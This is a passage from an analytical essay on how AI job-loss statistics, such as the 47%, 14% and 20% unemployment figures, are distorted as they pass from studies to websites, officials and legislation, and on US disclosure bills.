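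Howarth's version of the 47% instead changes the time frame. He updated the page in January 2026 and wrote that 47% of US workers are at risk of losing their jobs over "the coming decade", but Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" began in 2013. If editors keep updating the page without changing that wording, the deadline will always be ten years away and the forecast can never be proved wrong. The Forum's 2020 forecast kept its original deadline of 2025, but a marketing agency was still presenting it as a projection in 2025.

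Finally, officials quote the figures, which makes them look better established. Despite its title, the *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs* (2025) comes from the office of one congresswoman, Rep. Foushee. It lists "54,694 jobs lost in 2025", which is Challenger's count of announced cuts. It also says industry leaders predict that AI may eliminate up to half of entry-level jobs over the next decade. That is presumably Amodei's forecast, but the report omits "white-collar" and doubles the period.

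Foushee's staff also name 14 companies with "significant layoffs linked to AI restructuring". The cuts they list at Meta and Google include people who worked on AI, which doesn't look like AI replacing workers. They describe an "AI-focused restructuring" at the software company Synopsys, but according to the headline of the article they cite, the cuts followed a $35 billion merger.

International bodies do this too, sometimes more carefully. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, introduces the findings of Hui and colleagues as effects that "we have already seen" on the labour market. The next sentence makes clear that the findings concern freelancers on online platforms, but a reader who takes only the first sentence will get a much broader claim.

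### How 14% of workers lost their jobs to "AI"

The claim that 14% of workers have already lost a job to AI, which appears on many statistics pages, comes from a survey about robots.

Eric Dahlin, a sociologist at Brigham Young University (BYU), published the survey in the journal *Socius* in 2022. According to BYU's *Robots are taking over jobs*, he asked nearly 2,000 people to estimate what share of employees had seen their employers replace jobs with robots, then asked whether their own employer had ever replaced their job with one. About 14% said yes. Those people guessed that robots had taken 47% of all jobs, and everyone else guessed 29%. Dahlin concluded that people greatly exaggerate how many jobs robots take.

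*AI Taking Over Jobs*, from the technology site MSPoweruser, put the figure under a headline about AI but kept the word "robots". It listed the claim as "14% of workers claim to have already lost a job to 'robots'".

The same sentence appears in a table in SEO.AI's *AI Replacing Jobs Statistics* (2024), a page by a company that sells an AI writing tool. Elsewhere on the page, the company says that 14% of workers "have experienced job displacement due to AI", and in a third place it says the displacement was "due to automation or AI". It also misreports Dahlin's other result, presenting people's guesses about how many jobs robots had taken as the share of people who suspected job loss.

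After that, most of the pages leave out the robots:

- Winsome Marketing's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll Showing Deep Concern About Permanent Workforce Displacement* repeats SEO.AI's wording and credits "recent Socius data".
- National University first writes "a robot or AI-driven automation", then, further down, that 14% of all workers "have already been displaced by AI". It adds that the rate is higher among younger and mid-career workers in technology and creative fields, a detail missing from BYU's account of the survey.
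- Genius' *75+ NEW Statistics On AI Replacing Jobs (2025)* puts "displaced by AI" third among six statistics it hopes "will blow you away".
- DesignRush, a directory of marketing agencies, cites National University as its source.

Howarth keeps the reference to robots and the more exact figure of 13.7%. But he also writes that AI has displaced "hundreds of thousands" of workers, although 13.7% of US workers would be more than 20 million people.

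That total is suspiciously high. National University's own list puts the number of US manufacturing jobs lost to automation since 2000 at 1.7 million. For Dahlin's 14% to be right, robots would have to have taken more than ten times as many jobs, mostly outside factories. Some respondents probably counted other machines or software, or blamed a robot for a layoff that had another cause. Dahlin's conclusion that people overestimate the rate by two or three times has the same weakness, because it depends on 14% being the true rate.

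Winsome Marketing cited the mistaken version as reassuring evidence that displacement was "far from the sweeping automation apocalypse". But if AI had displaced one worker in seven by 2025, that would have been among the largest labour market shocks ever.

### Asking about AI itself

In summer 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, reports that about 3% said yes and 95% said no. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

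Dahlin asked about robots over a whole career and found 14%, while Dixon asked about AI over three and a half years and found 3%, so the drop doesn't mean that displacement has fallen. Dixon's figure is still the right one to quote for the claim on the statistics pages.

The 3% figure may still be too high. Three per cent of employed Americans is about 5 million people, more than 20 times the number of job cuts that employers have publicly blamed on AI since 2023. Employers don't announce many job losses, but workers also can't always tell why they lost a job, as Dixon points out. In a survey this size, 3% is about 38 people. If one respondent in 50 had ticked the wrong box or mistakenly blamed AI, that would account for 25 of them.

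The figure is too low in one respect, because YouGov interviewed only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had lost work to AI and not found more. Unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, counting them would add only about one percentage point. Counting people who had stopped looking for work would raise the figure further.

Similarly, IPPR (2026), a left-leaning think tank in London, reports that one in 25 British workers said they had already lost a job because of AI. It pairs this with its own estimate that AI could eventually displace up to eight million UK jobs, and argues for a legal duty on employers to consult workers about AI. Neither figure confirms the other, because the survey covers reported past losses and the estimate covers possible future ones.

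### Who gains from a large number

TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* examines the research that news articles and opinion pieces cite most. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and workers' rights, sorted 28 such publications by their conclusions. Thirteen find that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement. Another 13 find it unclear whether, when or how AI will do so, and two predict that new jobs and opportunities will offset any losses. In more than half of the first 13, the researchers had an AI model judge which tasks AI could do, as Sanders's staff did.

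TechEquity objects to three assumptions behind such research: that chatbots or non-experts can judge whether AI could do a real task, that a job is a list of separate tasks, and that employers will replace workers whose tasks AI can do. The first two objections apply to much of the research, but the third is unfair to some of it, including the Iceberg Index, because readers usually add that assumption themselves.

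TechEquity's own count doesn't support its claim that the more cautious studies "don't make headlines". It chose all 28 studies because the press cites them often, and as many were undecided as alarming. Journalists may well give the alarming ones more prominence, but TechEquity would have to count headlines to show that.

The group argues more convincingly that the idea of unstoppable AI suits companies that want to present layoffs as inevitable. Others gain too. SEO.AI interrupts its list several times to advertise its software, MSPoweruser tells readers it may earn a commission on purchases, and National University ends by advising people to "invest in upskilling", which it sells. Winsome Marketing, which helps companies with AI, gains from a reassuring story. A large number gives politicians a reason to hold a hearing or introduce a bill. Sanders said he feared the 97 million figure "may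 be an underestimate", according to Tech.co's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade*.

None of this makes a figure wrong. It does help explain why so few people along the way went back to Dahlin's survey.

### What the public expects

In March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier, while 7% expected an increase and 18% expected little difference (Quinnipiac University, 2026). TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs, making Americans the third most pessimistic of the nations surveyed. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who on the whole expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs.

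People are much less worried about their own jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's figure as 30%, up from 21% a year before. The magazine calls this "almost a 10 percent increase", but a rise of nine percentage points from 21% is an increase of more than 40%. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers told Gallup that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. When SHRM, the American association for personnel managers, surveyed 20,262 workers in 2025, most put the chance of automation or generative AI displacing their current job at 10% or less.

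The gap between 70% and 30% could arise because people judge their own jobs by what they see at work and other people's jobs by what they see in the news. It could also reflect optimism, since someone can reasonably expect fewer jobs overall and still expect to keep her own.

The British public underestimated how many jobs AI could affect and, if employers are right, overestimated how much it was replacing workers. King's College London found that people guessed 35% of UK workers were in jobs with tasks AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate of 70%. But 32% of the public thought AI was mainly replacing workers, compared with 12% of employers. Employers have a reason to play replacement down, though, and 22% of them said they had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI.

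These polls can't show whether viral statistics caused the worry, because between April 2025 and March 2026 AI systems also improved a great deal and more employers blamed AI for layoffs. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports growing concern about jobs among young adults, who have also had more trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI. An experiment could separate these influences by showing a forecast of job losses to a randomly chosen half of the respondents, then asking everyone about retraining, taxes and regulation. Any difference between the halves would be the effect of the forecast.

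### A forecast behind a bill to collect data

In November 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Mark Warner announced a bill to make employers report AI's effects on jobs. In the release from Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley said that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years.

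The technology careers site Built In traces the figure to Amodei, so the "experts" were one chief executive. Fox News then ran a headline in which senators warned of 20% unemployment, which turned an opinion Axios had reported in May into a Senate warning and left out the lower half of the range. Sanders's staff had also cited Amodei's forecast right after their ChatGPT result, which makes the two look like independent estimates that agree.

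The case for the bill doesn't depend on the forecast. If anything, uncertainty is a better reason to collect data. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce a House version in June 2026, made that argument, saying AI would transform the economy but that "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent", according to Giella.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report four numbers every quarter: people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work, people hired because of AI, jobs left unfilled because of it, and people in retraining. The Labor Department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to large private companies. A second bill, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would instead add questions about AI to federal surveys, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks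 (2026). That fits a finding in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a study Congress requested, that the country needs better measurement of AI's effects on workers.

### What the states ask employers

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 951 | Signed 30 September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure |
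| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technological change |
| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, unsigned on 27 August 2026 | Yearly figures on jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, including posts left unfilled |

California's law adds a disclosure to the state's existing WARN notices. It leaves the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* by the employment law firm Littler. According to Giella, the state must also publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement and study AI's effect on hiring. Besides covering layoffs, Connecticut's act requires companies to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

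New York's WARN form already has a box for layoffs caused by AI, which no employer ticked in the first year. The state's new act would go much further. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says it would cover listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees, and that the labour department would publish the results by industry, region and business size. In the same release, the act's sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, warned that without action the state could lose "the first two-thirds of our career pipeline". Like Hawley, she argued for better data using a figure for which she gave no source.

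The insurance company with 100 employees would report nothing under a WARN law. New York's act would require it to report the one worker it displaced and the three posts it left unfilled. It would also have to report how many of its six new hires were due to AI, which its manager could only guess.

All of these laws and bills rely on employers to judge what caused a layoff. Hawley and Warner's bill counts layoffs "substantially due" to AI but doesn't define "substantially". The laws and bills would also all miss jobs lost at rival firms.

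### Does alarm help?

The best argument for publicising frightening figures is that solid evidence will arrive too late to be useful. An article in PoliticsHome, a British political news site, argues that concrete predictions won't come until "very late in the day", because displacement depends on laws, people's preferences and the cost of human workers as well as on what AI can do. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, one member complained that the government did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI removes jobs much faster than it creates them. Testing one would be sensible even if it is unlikely, just as banks test themselves against crashes they don't expect.

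Planners need to know which kind of harm to prepare for, as well as how bad it could get. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, one witness said the evidence was "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organisation in Indianapolis, told senators that the greatest long-term risk was disruption of the career paths on which people gain experience. He added that employers aren't telling him about mass unemployment, according to Rev's transcript of the hearing. A government preparing for 20% unemployment would spend on benefits and retraining for people who lose jobs, which would do little for graduates who haven't been hired.

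Fear of job losses can also push people towards measures that wouldn't protect jobs. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that employment fears have partly fuelled opposition to AI as voters reject data centres. Stopping one data centre wouldn't save a local designer's job, since her clients can use AI that runs in another state, and the town would lose some construction work. Blocking enough of them might slow AI down everywhere. Cameron cites an analysis for the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, that includes a scenario where regulation and public scepticism keep the effects on jobs manageable. That would help workers at risk but also delay whatever good AI does.

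If unemployment is still near 4% in 2030, politicians who quoted 20% unemployment will also find it harder to get money for the smaller problem of young people shut out of office careers. SHRM already contrasts talk of mass displacement with employers' long-standing belief that there are too few US workers. It cites the ChatGPT-based figure as a warning from the Senate committee.

An exaggerated number does harm mainly when a policy needs the number to be right. A state that uses the Iceberg Index to rank occupations doesn't need the 11.7% figure, and employers can report AI's effects whether unemployment is heading for 5% or 20%. But the size of a tax on automation or a fund for displaced workers depends on the forecast, and the viral figures are too unreliable to set it.

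So far, alarm about AI job losses in the United States has mostly led to demands for data, which is one of its more useful results. But the disclosure rules that states have enacted apply to mass layoffs, where there is little evidence of AI's effect. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would count unfilled posts and reduced hours, where AI may be having more of its effect. In late August, the bill's supporters were still asking the governor to sign it.
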